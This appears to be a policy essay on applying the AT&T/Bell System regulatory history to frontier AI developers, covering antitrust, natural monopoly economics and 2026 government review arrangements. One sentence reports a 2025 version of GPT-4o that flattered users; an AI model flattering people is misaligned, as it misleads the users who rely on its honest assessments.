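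Companies could also share the cost voluntarily. Butler recommends the microchip industry's consortia, which pay universities for research that helps every member without favouring any of them. Members can use the results without paying royalties, and the university can sell them to everyone else. Safety research would often fit this arrangement, although competitors that cooperate may need permission under antitrust law. The local telephone companies tried something similar after 1984 with Bellcore, a laboratory they jointly owned. They all paid for its core projects, but each could limit its spending on other projects that did not benefit its own business. They soon began to compete in new markets and to withhold information from one another. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from limiting their contributions, but not from withholding information. Bell's researchers could ask the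 company's own engineers about the network they were building, while an outside institute would need a legal right to study the developers' newest models before it could do much with the money.

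## Why did the arrangement break down?

The rule that kept answering machines off AT&T's lines was the first part of the arrangement to break down. AT&T's tariff, the schedule of charges and conditions it filed with the FCC, banned customers from attaching anything the telephone company had not supplied. The ban dated from 1911. According to History of Computer Communications, the Bell companies thought it applied even to a plastic cover on the telephone book in a public booth.

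### A cup and a radio cradle

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. The Bell companies told sellers and users that it broke the rules, and in December 1948 its maker complained to the FCC. The commission held hearings in 1950, heard final arguments in November 1951, and took four more years to reject the complaint. It accepted that the cup did no physical harm to the network, but objected that the person at the other end heard a quieter and slightly distorted voice.

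A federal appeals court overturned the decision in November 1956. Judge Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, pointed out that a caller could produce the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which nobody proposed to ban. He held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". He also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

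AT&T revised its tariff but still banned devices that connected its lines to another system. One was the Carterfone, a cradle that held a telephone handset and linked it to a two-way radio, so someone on the telephone could talk to someone in a vehicle. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, had sold about 3,500 by 1966. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court sent the tariff question to the FCC.

In June 1968 the FCC struck down the whole ban. AT&T had argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled everything attached to it. Commissioner Johnson (1968), in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, replied that one company did not need to supply all the connecting equipment, just as the parts for a space probe did not need to come from a single source. AT&T could still keep out harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards.

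Temin describes how H.I. Romnes, who became AT&T's chairman in 1967, expected new business from a network with many kinds of equipment at its ends. But AT&T replaced its ban on connecting competitors' devices with a rule that they had to connect through a protective box, which customers rented from AT&T. Judge Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.*, summarized the evidence that these boxes were expensive, often unavailable and sometimes delivered late. AT&T had concluded that it could certify safe devices instead, but it resisted certification to "buy time" while it reorganized. The FCC did not prescribe a standard plug for simple equipment until 1975. When certification replaced the boxes, the network kept working, and AT&T could not prove at trial that removing them had done any harm.

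A panel of the National Academy of Sciences thought, as AT&T did, that the network needed some protection. But AT&T sold competing equipment, and it both decided how much protection was enough and exempted its own identical equipment from needing the protective box. If an AI developer cited safety to keep other companies' products off its systems, a regulator would face the same problem and would need its own engineers to judge the claim.

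### MCI and the busy routes

The FCC began long-distance competition by allowing private networks, but the courts extended it to ordinary calls over the commission's objections. In 1959 the FCC let companies use microwave radio to connect their own offices. Ten years later it let Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI) sell private lines between St. Louis and Chicago for a flat monthly rate. MCI then began a service called Execunet, which anyone with an ordinary telephone could use by dialling an access code. The FCC refused to allow Execunet because it was a regular long-distance service, which MCI had no permission to offer. The federal appeals court in Washington overruled the commission in 1977, and in a second decision held that AT&T had to connect Execunet's calls.

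AT&T's main defense was that competitors were "creamskimming", taking the profitable routes and leaving it the rest. Suppose a call costs $1 to carry on a busy route and $3 on a quiet one, and AT&T charges $2 on both. A competitor that serves only the busy route can charge $1.50 and still make 50 cents a call. AT&T is left with the quiet route, where it loses $1 a call, and has to raise prices there. AT&T also said that long-distance profits kept local bills low, so local customers would end up paying for the competition.

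The arithmetic is right, but AT&T could have responded by cutting its price on the busy route. It said FCC policy prevented this. Greene found no direct FCC rule against charging different prices on different routes, and thought AT&T should have followed the commission's newer policy of encouraging competition. AT&T instead used its control of the local lines. General Electric, for example, wanted to replace a private network it leased from AT&T with its own, one piece at a time, but AT&T's connection rules forced General Electric to either lease the whole network or build all of it. After the Execunet decisions, AT&T filed a tariff that would have charged MCI three and a half times what it had been paying for essentially the same connections. Negotiations reduced this to about one and a half times the earlier price.

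### Where telephone service ended and computing began

The 1956 decree limited AT&T to regulated communications. This boundary was workable while telephone exchanges only connected calls, but by the 1960s computers were sending data over telephone lines, and telephone equipment was beginning to process data itself.

The FCC tried to draw the boundary in a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries, which began in 1966. In its first decision, in 1971, it ruled that data processing was not a communications service and that a telephone company had to sell it separately, so that the company could not raise telephone rates to pay for its computing business. *A Lesson from the Landmark AT&T Breakup* (Kramer, 2022) explains why this did not settle the matter. If AT&T built data processing into a telephone and rented out the telephone as part of regulated service, customers would get the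 processing with their telephone line, and independent computer companies would struggle to sell them anything.

In 1980 the FCC tried again, separating "basic" service, which only carries information, from "enhanced" service, which combines carrying it with any data processing. A line between two offices was basic, while a service that translated messages between two incompatible computers was enhanced, even though the customer might think of both as sending a message. The FCC kept regulating the prices of basic service but stopped regulating enhanced services and customers' equipment, which AT&T had to sell through a separate subsidiary.

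The FCC had just deregulated a group of products, but the decree seemed to let AT&T sell only regulated ones. AT&T filed a motion in the New Jersey court that had approved the decree, and Judge Biunno (1981) ruled on it in September 1981. The settlement four months later made the question moot.

By then the limit was also keeping AT&T from competing with IBM, though AT&T had some of the best computer engineers in the country. A rule that let an AI developer sell models but not applications would need a similar boundary, and the regulator would probably have to redraw it more often than every nine years.

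### The lawsuit

The Justice Department sued AT&T on 20 November 1974. It alleged that AT&T had obstructed competing long-distance companies and equipment makers, and that the Bell operating companies bought mainly from Western Electric even when other suppliers were better or cheaper. It asked the court to separate Western Electric and the operating companies from AT&T. Bruce Owen, a former economist at the department, told an interviewer that telephone technology was advancing more slowly than it would have under competition. AT&T had meanwhile asked Congress for a law against its new rivals, according to the Congressional Research Service (1984).

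Disputes over jurisdiction and evidence delayed the case for years. The trial opened in January 1981, and the government called nearly a hundred witnesses. AT&T then asked Judge Greene to dismiss the case, and in September he refused. He wrote that the evidence so far showed that the Bell System had broken the antitrust laws in several ways over a long period, but that AT&T would have a full chance to rebut it. AT&T called about 250 witnesses. The two sides settled before the trial ended, so no court gave a final verdict.

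The Defense Department opposed the suit, as it had the 1949 suit. AT&T's lawyers put into evidence a paper the department had prepared, which said that a break-up would endanger military communications. This angered Greene, who pointed out that AT&T had itself drafted the Defense Secretary's letter against separating Western Electric in the 1950s, and he saw a similar collaboration in 1981. The Commerce Department also wanted to keep AT&T whole, partly because of growing competition from Japan. A task force that included both departments, but not the Justice Department, advised President Reagan to have the case dropped.

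The decision fell to William Baxter, a former law professor who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". The new Attorney General supported Baxter, mainly because he resented other departments interfering in the Justice Department's work, according to the Federal Judicial Center. The security argument that had saved the Bell System in 1956 failed in 1981, but it might have succeeded if different people had held those two jobs.

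### Baxter's theory

Baxter thought that price regulation itself gave AT&T a reason to act unfairly in other markets. Suppose a company sells a regulated service, such as local calls, and also sells telephones in an open market. Its telephone engineers cost $10 million a year. If the company records that expense as a cost of local service, the regulator lets it collect another $10 million from local customers. Profit on local service stays the same, and profit on telephones rises by $10 million. The company could also use the money to sell telephones at prices no competitor could match.

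An unregulated monopoly would gain nothing by moving an expense from one account to another. It already charges local customers as much as it profitably can, and the move wouldn't make them willing to pay more.

The same reasoning applies to competitors that need the company's network. Suppose a long-distance company could make $20 million a year if it had good connections to local customers. An unregulated owner of the local lines could charge for access and keep most of that $20 million, so it would have little reason to shut out an efficient competitor. A regulated owner can't raise its access price, but it can delay connections and repairs until customers switch to its own long-distance service, where regulators watch its profits less closely.

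In practice, it is hard for a regulator to catch every misplaced expense and slow repair, because the company knows far more about its costs and its network than the regulator does. The company also gains each time the regulator misses something, so Baxter wanted to remove the motive. If the local lines belonged to a company that sold nothing else, it would have no other business to subsidize and no long-distance service to favor.

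The theory fits AT&T's treatment of MCI better than it fits AT&T's accounts. AT&T said that long distance subsidized local service, not the reverse, and if local prices were below cost, there was less money to divert to other businesses. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, call AT&T's incentive to exclude competitors debatable, because the FCC should have prevented such conduct. But the FCC's record suggests that it couldn't prevent it. Two former heads of the bureau that regulated AT&T testified that the FCC had never been able to enforce the law against the company effectively.

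Baxter's argument would apply if a government capped the price of a protected developer's AI models but let it sell applications freely. Developers already compete with some of their own customers, and a price cap on the models would give them more reason to favor their own products.

### The settlement

AT&T's executives expected to lose the trial, and above all they wanted to keep Western Electric. They had hoped Congress would pass a milder law, but a House subcommittee chairman introduced a stricter bill in late 1981. The local companies were the least profitable part of the business. On 8 January 1982 AT&T agreed to give them up, and with them about three-quarters of its assets. It kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and long distance, and it escaped the 1956 limits. Most newspapers reported this as a victory for AT&T.

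The 22 local companies became seven regional ones, soon nicknamed the Baby Bells. They had to give every long-distance company connections equal to AT&T's in type, quality and price. They could not make equipment, carry long-distance calls or sell information services. The government thus lifted one line-of-business limit and imposed another, this time on the companies that owned the local lines.

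AT&T and the Justice Department tried to avoid a public review by calling the deal a mere change to the 1956 decree. Greene called their reasoning "disingenuous" and held a review anyway, which drew more than 600 comments. He rejected the older idea of splitting off Western Electric and Bell Labs instead of the local companies, because it would have left local and long-distance service, where the evidence of misconduct was strongest, under one owner and might have damaged Bell Labs. He let the Baby Bells sell equipment made by other companies and publish the Yellow Pages, and he barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for seven years.

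Greene also agreed to end the compulsory patent licences. He reasoned that it made sense for AT&T to share the results of its research while local customers paid for it. After the break-up, AT&T would have to pay for research as its competitors did, and he thought it would be unfair to require only AT&T to share its results.

AT&T was right that local bills would go up. Customers also said they were less satisfied with their service in the years after the break-up.

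### Did the break-up increase innovation?

Watzinger and Schnitzer tested the effect on innovation by counting patents with American inventors. They treated a narrow field of technology as affected by the break-up if Bell had received at least five patents in it from 1965 to 1974. They then compared 232 such fields with 6,144 others in the same broader categories, where Bell had been less active. The method, called difference-in-differences, calculates:

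effect = (change in Bell's fields) − (change in similar fields)

If yearly patents rose by 50 in Bell's fields and by 30 in the others, the estimated effect would be 20 patents a year. Subtracting one rise from the other removes anything that raised patenting equally in both groups, such as a growing economy. The estimate assumes that without the settlement the two groups would have continued to move together, as they had from 1970 until then.

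After the settlement, patents in Bell's fields rose by 19.0 percent relative to other fields, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.0 to 31.1 percent. The central estimate is 1,065 extra patents a year from 1982 to 1990, or 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors. Companies that already held patents produced 63 percent of the increase. Inventors also worked on a wider range of problems, since the number of active subfields rose by about 8.9 percent.

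Other suppliers had gained access to the customers they had lacked after 1956. The share of equipment that the Bell companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. This is good evidence that foreclosure had held back inventions. It is less certain how much of the increase came from the break-up itself, because the FCC had deregulated equipment and enhanced services only two years earlier. Watzinger and Schnitzer checked whether changes in regulation and patent law could explain the result and thought it unlikely.

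Bell's own patenting fell. No comparable company existed, so the economists compared Bell with a weighted average of the patent counts of IBM (49 percent), Kodak (40 percent) and General Electric (11 percent), which had matched Bell's record before 1982. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this average, a fall of 24 percent. The government had dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it settled with AT&T. If that encouraged IBM to patent more, the estimate exaggerates Bell's decline.

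Watzinger and Schnitzer apply a similar method to Bell's most important patents, those in the top tenth of their field by citations. They estimate that Bell's successors filed about 16 more such patents a year, up from an average of 42.5. They suggest that a monopoly has little reason to replace its own products, and that competition gave Bell a reason to do so.

### What patents leave out

Patents are a poor measure of basic research. Shannon's information theory was mathematics, which nobody could patent, and a physicist may work for ten years on a question that never leads to a product. Bell Labs could have cut much of this work without reducing its patent count. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that research done there between 1982 and 1990 won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest prize in computing. The prizes show that excellent work continued, but many of the people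 who did it had joined under the old system, and Watzinger and Schnitzer's data stop in 1990.

Bell Labs later declined. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business, with most of Bell Labs, as Lucent Technologies. Lucent shrank drastically after the telecommunications bust of 2000 and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. The combined company largely withdrew from basic physics in 2008, and Nokia bought it in 2016. The break-up probably contributed to this decline, because it ended the licence fees that had paid for the research. Lucent's collapse, more than fifteen years after the break-up, also contributed. The patent study therefore supports the claim that the industry as a whole became more inventive, but it does not show that the country lost nothing when the protected laboratory disappeared.

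### Rules, separation or both?

Greene concluded that rules about conduct would fail as long as AT&T owned the local lines. He wrote that over thirty years AT&T had tended to move from one anticompetitive practice to another as regulators and courts stopped each one. A court order narrow enough to enforce would miss the next practice, and the court would need a large permanent staff, in effect a second FCC, to enforce an order that covered everything.

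Kramer instead concludes from the same case that the country needed both a regulator and antitrust enforcers. The FCC had spent about twenty years working out what an equal connection was and where telephone service ended. The settlement adopted much of this work, including the distinction between basic and enhanced services. But breaking up AT&T took a lawsuit, because the FCC was unwilling, and perhaps legally unable, to do it.

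Kramer's account fits the evidence better, because the equipment dispute is an exception to Greene's rule. The FCC opened that market with a standard plug and a certification scheme before AT&T was broken up, and anyone could check whether a telephone fitted the plug. Equal treatment in long distance depended on thousands of installations and repairs by Bell employees. The rules for it worked badly until the owner of the lines had no reason to cheat. Even on equipment, small companies had to wait more than twenty years after the Hush-A-Phone decision for the FCC to finish opening the market.

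Separation also needed continued supervision. The Justice Department promised to report every three years on whether the limits on the Baby Bells were still necessary, as Judge Williams later recounted. By 1987 Greene was considering motions to remove all of the limits. Congress replaced the settlement with a new telecommunications law in February 1996, and the Justice Department (1996) asked the court to end the decree. The companies then began to merge. One Baby Bell, SBC, bought AT&T for $16 billion in 2005 and took its name. Another, by then called Verizon, bought MCI.

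Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) treats this as a warning that competition policy needs constant attention. It recommends rules against discrimination in access to AI models and computing power, enforced by an expert agency. Schnitzer and Watzinger are more cautious about copying the break-up. They think a break-up could help innovation today if a company controls something its competitors cannot do without, and if those competitors are ready to enter once they can get it. MCI and the equipment makers had been trying to enter for years before 1984. If a government had protected a single AI developer for a decade before breaking it up, there might be no competitors left to enter the market.

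## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

The argument for tolerating AT&T's monopoly was largely that one telephone network cost less than two. A government could use the same argument to protect a single frontier AI developer, and several economists and lawyers think AI has a similar cost structure.

### The cost test

Economists have a formal test for natural monopoly. Write *C*(*Q*) for the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, and suppose two firms would produce *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, which add up to *Q*. The market passes the test if

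*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

for every way of dividing *Q*. Economists call such costs subadditive.

A developer pays once for the computation that produces a model (training), however many people use the model. It pays for the computation that answers questions (inference) each time someone asks one. Suppose training costs $1 billion, inference costs $1 per million tokens, and customers want 5 quadrillion tokens a year, which is close to Goldstein and Salib's rough figures for ChatGPT. In the first year, one developer can serve everyone for $6 billion, of which $5 billion goes to inference. Two developers that each train a model and split the customers together spend $7 billion.

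AI passes the test for natural monopoly in this example, but so would any product with a fixed cost and a constant cost per unit, because a second firm always pays the fixed cost again. The size of the duplicated cost is more informative. Here a second developer adds 17 percent to the total cost. If training cost $5 billion and inference $1 billion, which is more like a telephone network with expensive wires and cheap calls, a second developer would add 83 percent.

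The same figures give the largest number of developers that the market can support. With a price *P*, an inference cost *c* and a training cost *F*, that number is

*n* = (*P* − *c*) × *Q* / *F*

At $2 per million tokens, customers pay $10 billion a year. After inference costs, $5 billion is left, enough to train five models. But that price is hard to maintain. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with two factories that make identical ping-pong balls. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of making one more ball, so neither factory recovers what it cost to build. A market can therefore move towards monopoly even if customers are willing to pay enough to support several suppliers.

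### Why AI might become a monopoly

The legal scholar Narechania (2022) argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that some uses of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where development is very expensive and network effects are strong. He thought public regulation usually works better than competition in such markets, as it had for railways and telephones. But he conceded that the fixed costs of software look small compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating them wastes less.

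Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The best models were so similar that users preferred the top one to the second only about 55 percent of the time.

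Korinek and Vipra still worried about the future, because spending on computing power for leading models had roughly tripled every year. In the example, if the cost of training rises from $1 billion to $3 billion and demand stays the same, the market can support only one developer instead of five. If demand also triples, it can still support five. They thought it unclear whether training costs or demand would grow faster. The version published in *Economic Policy* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) also describes the market as fiercely competitive but possibly tending towards concentration.

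*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out a broader list of factors, including whether competitors sell the same product, whether they could recover their investment if they left the market, and whether one model can serve many lines of business. The last is largely true of AI, since the same model can check computer code and plan a holiday. A developer can therefore spread its training costs over far more customers than a company that builds a separate system for each task.

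User data could add to the leader's advantage. The developer of the first successful application can use customer data to improve it before any competitor has customers. The improvements attract more customers, who provide more data. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, expected this process, together with the cost of computing power, to leave only one or a few foundation models for many types of application. The effect is less direct than in telephony, because a new ChatGPT user helps other users only if OpenAI learns something useful from the new user's queries.

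Narechania and Sitaraman also looked at the industries that supply AI developers. The estimates they collected in 2023 put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips between 80 and 95 percent. ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of the machines needed to print the smallest chips, and each machine cost up to $200 million. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing, and some business customers said that even a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch providers.

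A cloud company that also builds models could favour its own developers or squeeze their competitors. Korinek and Vipra gave the example of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing its own models. This resembles the Western Electric problem, except that AT&T shut out other manufacturers by controlling the buyers of equipment, while a cloud company would shut out other developers by controlling the supply of computing power.

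Such exclusive deals seem to have become less common. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) found that developers usually dealt with several large platforms, which makes it harder for any one platform to cut a developer off. A chip monopoly also does not necessarily lead to a model monopoly. Nvidia has good reason to want many developers competing for its chips, because a single large buyer could bargain for lower prices.

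### What cheap followers change

In reply, Goldstein and Salib first consider what happens after the leader has trained its model. OpenAI reported spending more than $100 million to train GPT-4. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's method. They put the gap between the two models at about a year, but it was closer to 21 months, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

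They also cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. Suppose a follower in the example waits 16 months and trains an equal model for $250 million. The table compares the cost, including training, of a year's service from one firm and from two.

| | One firm | Two firms | Added by the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, two developers with equal training costs | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17% |
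| AI, follower trains for a quarter of the cost | $6 billion | $6.25 billion | 4% |
| Costs more like a telephone network's | $6 billion | $11 billion | 83% |

AI still meets the formal test for a natural monopoly, and Goldstein and Salib accept that the follower's spending is in some sense wasted. But the waste is small, and the leader's monopoly doesn't last long. If the leader charges $2 per million tokens, the follower can charge $1.20. If the follower won half the customers at that price, it would earn $500 million a year above its inference costs, twice what it spent on training.

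This assumes that the leader keeps its price at $2. Since it has already paid for training, the leader could cut its price almost to $1 and still cover the cost of each query. The follower would then never recover its $250 million, and if it expected this, it might stay out. In practice many companies have entered, some for reasons that the example leaves out. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta could give its Llama models away because it made its money from advertising. Customers also differ in whether they prefer Claude's manner or the code it writes, or prefer ChatGPT, and Goldstein and Salib therefore expect many to keep paying for both.

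Followers also benefit from diminishing returns to computing power. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to its training computation raised to the power −0.05. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computation makes only about 12 percent more errors. Halving the error rate takes about a million times as much computation. A model slightly worse than the best can therefore be far cheaper. Some customers will still pay a lot for the best one, especially for long tasks in which a single mistake ruins the result.

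But the cost of matching earlier leading models may not stay low. Suppose the leading model costs $1 billion today, the cost of leading models triples every year, and the cost of matching any given model halves every eight months. Matching today's model a year from now would cost about $350 million. Three years after that, matching a model that was then a year old would cost nearly $10 billion. The follower would still pay much less than the leader, but a small company could no longer afford it.

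Goldstein and Salib's second argument is that user data no longer matters much. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning. They give a model hard problems with answers a computer can check, such as math problems, and let it make many attempts. Training then strengthens whatever led to the correct answers. Engineers can build the well-designed problems and virtual environments this requires without having any customers. Too much training on what users like may even do harm, and Goldstein and Salib cite OpenAI's trouble in 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered people.

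They concede that user data could become important again if models learn jobs such as an electrician's by guiding people through real work. Even so, the data argument looks like the weakest part of the case for natural monopoly. Korinek and Vipra, who share the worry about concentration, agree that user data is not the main source of improvement. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* adds that developers can choose among open and commercial datasets. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument from user data, but it may strengthen the one from fixed costs, because a developer pays to build virtual environments once, however many customers it has.

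Their third argument is that some market power helps pay for invention. In the example, how much is needed depends on the cost of training. At $2 per million tokens, a developer serving the whole market earns $5 billion a year above its inference costs, so it recovers a training cost of $1 billion in less than three months. If training cost $10 billion, it would need two years. If a follower arrived after 16 months, the leader would have recovered only about $6.7 billion, and a leader that foresaw this might not train the model at all. Schneier on Security describes a similar problem, in which models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. AI developers could therefore have too little market power to pay for the next model.

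### The market in late 2026

Goldstein and Salib counted three leading developers in early 2026, or perhaps four including xAI. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still had the strongest public models. The lead has changed hands, which one would not expect if the market were settling into a monopoly. OpenAI was first in the ranking that Korinek and Vipra used in November 2024. Two years later, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, ranked Anthropic's newest model first.

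Revenue is still concentrated, but less so in a single company. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products relied on OpenAI's models, together took 69 percent of a market worth only about $3 billion, according to Korinek and Vipra. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Revenue grew more than thirtyfold in about three years, while training costs that tripled every year would have grown about 27-fold. On this very rough comparison, demand has kept pace with training costs, so the number of developers that the market can support has not shrunk.

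*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This can make competition more wasteful, because training becomes a larger share of the total cost. If inference in the example became 13 times cheaper and demand stayed the same, serving everyone would cost about $385 million a year. A second developer that spent $1 billion on training would then add about 70 percent to the total cost. If customers then used 13 times as many tokens, the figure would return to 17 percent. Cheaper inference therefore makes competition less wasteful only if people use much more of it, whereas cheaper training for followers does not depend on higher use to have that effect.

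In August 2026 Schneier on Security put open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading companies. But this competition depends on companies continuing to release their models' weights, and they can stop. Goldstein and Salib list Alibaba's Qwen among the open-weight models that trail the leaders, but in November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights (Bloomberg 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). Even a free model needs chips to run on, and its licence may restrict large competitors. Meta, for example, required anyone serving more than 700 million users to ask its permission.

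A good alternative also helps only if customers can switch to it. According to OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the expected economic gains from AI depend partly on users being able to switch at low cost. Schneier on Security describes the best models as basically commodities, which should make switching easy. But R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that business customers who build on these models complain about high switching costs. A company that has tested its software against one model has to repeat much of that work for another, so a follower may need to be noticeably cheaper or better to win that company's business.

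Evidence about unreleased models is the hardest to judge. In an October 2026 note, the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams credited an internal Anthropic model with the proof behind a major new result in her field. Estimates of how far followers lag behind the leader usually compare public models, so they can miss a lead held by an unreleased one.

Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster, and so pulls further ahead. This could produce a monopoly even if training were cheap and user data worthless. The loop would stall if further progress became difficult quickly enough, or if competitors had equally good tools. Public rankings so far don't show one developer pulling away from the others, but customers would probably be among the last to learn of a lead in unreleased models.

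Overall, the evidence fits a small group of competing developers much better than a natural monopoly. The argument from fixed costs is still serious, because it depends on whether demand keeps growing as fast as the cost of training.

### Three markets the bargain might face

In the first case, the followers fall behind and one developer wins nearly the whole market without government help. This is closest to how AT&T described itself, although AT&T had also bought many of its competitors. The government could not offer the developer a protected position, because the developer would already have one. The government could still impose duties by statute, as Congress did in 1934 without giving AT&T any new privilege. If it also controlled prices, it would face the difficulties with chips and falling costs described earlier.

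A law that regulated an AI developer as a natural monopoly would also need a way to end that regulation. Goldstein and Salib quote a textbook's criticism that regulation often outlasts the natural monopoly. Railways had a large cost advantage in the late nineteenth century and lost much of it to trucks from the 1920s. AI costs change far faster. The law could expire on a fixed date unless the regulator showed that the developer still had no serious competitor.

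A monopoly created by state licence would be harder to defend on grounds of cost. In the example, keeping out the follower saves $250 million in training, but if the licensed developer then charges $2 per million tokens instead of the $1.20 that competition might have produced, customers pay $4 billion a year more. A licence would therefore need another justification, such as safety. The nearest precedent for such a licence is the Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which let AT&T merge with competitors despite the antitrust laws, rather than the letter of 1913, which promised competition.

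The government would at first have a strong hold over the developer because it could threaten to revoke its licence. That threat would weaken as other developers closed or moved abroad, since nobody would be left to take over. The government would also have to stop people from using open-weight models, or the monopoly would exist mainly in law. AT&T's competitors needed wires, poles and usually a connection to its network, whereas anyone with the right computers can copy a model. An American licence also would not bind a developer in China.

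The third possibility is a stable group of three or four developers, which is closest to the market of late 2026. *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, a summary of an interview with Narechania, calls a market that a few firms can supply most efficiently a natural oligopoly. In that case, the best telephone comparison is today's mobile industry rather than the Bell System. Lawrence wrote *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* when he was policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. He points out that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile each pay for a separate national network, and he credits competition between such networks, rather than rules that made companies share facilities, with encouraging regular upgrades.

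The AT&T bargain fits this market badly because there is no monopoly to protect. Congress could instead impose the same duties on every developer above a certain size, much as common carrier law covered both AT&T and its small competitors. The government might still let these developers cooperate on safety, but it would have to watch for price-fixing, which is easier among four firms than among forty.

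A small group of developers could also be enormous without having monopoly profits to give up. Goldstein and Salib imagine four developers in 2045 that each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only 1 percent of it as profit. Goldstein and Salib still expect such companies to be "immensely powerful". A safety duty that cost 2 percent of revenue would make any one of these developers lose money if it alone had to comply, but if all four had to, they could all raise their prices by about 2 percent without losing customers to one another.

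## What are AI developers and the US government already trading?

None of the leading AI developers had a monopoly in 2026, but they were already trading other things with the US government. Some of these trades were in effect by December, and others were only proposed.

| Exchange | What the government gives | What developers owe | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access (in effect) | Advance notice of official concerns | Unreleased models for government testing | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
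| Release limits (used in summer 2026) | Permission to release a model | Delays, and limits on who can use it | Federal officials, partly through export controls |
| White House accord (in effect) | No new regulation for now | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Mainly each company's own board |
| National testing system (proposed) | One set of rules for the whole country | Independent tests before release | A federal agency or a supervised industry body |
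| Antitrust waiver (proposed) | Permission to agree on limits with competitors | Undecided | Antitrust agencies and courts |
| Certification (proposed) | Protection from some lawsuits | Compliance with a private certifier's standards | The certifier, the government body that licenses it, and courts |

### Early access to new models

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to show the government early versions of their models. According to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads testing of the models' capabilities and security. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of the most capable new models up to 30 days before their release. PPC Land calls this "a full circle" because Trump had revoked President Biden's mandatory requirements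 on his first day back in office.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the order as an important step. The order placed little burden on them, since a developer could decline a review, and one that took part might learn of an official objection before announcing a release date.

Officials also wanted to use the models. The order directed the Treasury Department to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, as EY explains. In May the Department of War had announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A government that buys from a developer has more influence over it than one that only tests its models. But it also has a reason to protect its supplier, as the Defense Department did when it argued against breaking up the Bell System.

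The terms of the review were confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of policy advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish them. Telephone law, by contrast, required AT&T to publish its charges and conditions, so the maker of the Hush-A-Phone knew which rule to challenge. A company that suspects the government of treating a competitor's model more leniently has no published terms to check.

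### Permission to release

The federal government took much stronger action in the summer of 2026, when it restricted or delayed new models from two companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to delay the full release and split the model into tiers with restricted access.

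These limits mattered because a developer loses sales while it waits. The imaginary developer in the pricing example has revenue of $28 billion a year. If its newest models bring in half of that, a four-week suspension would cost it about $1.1 billion, unless customers switched to its older models.

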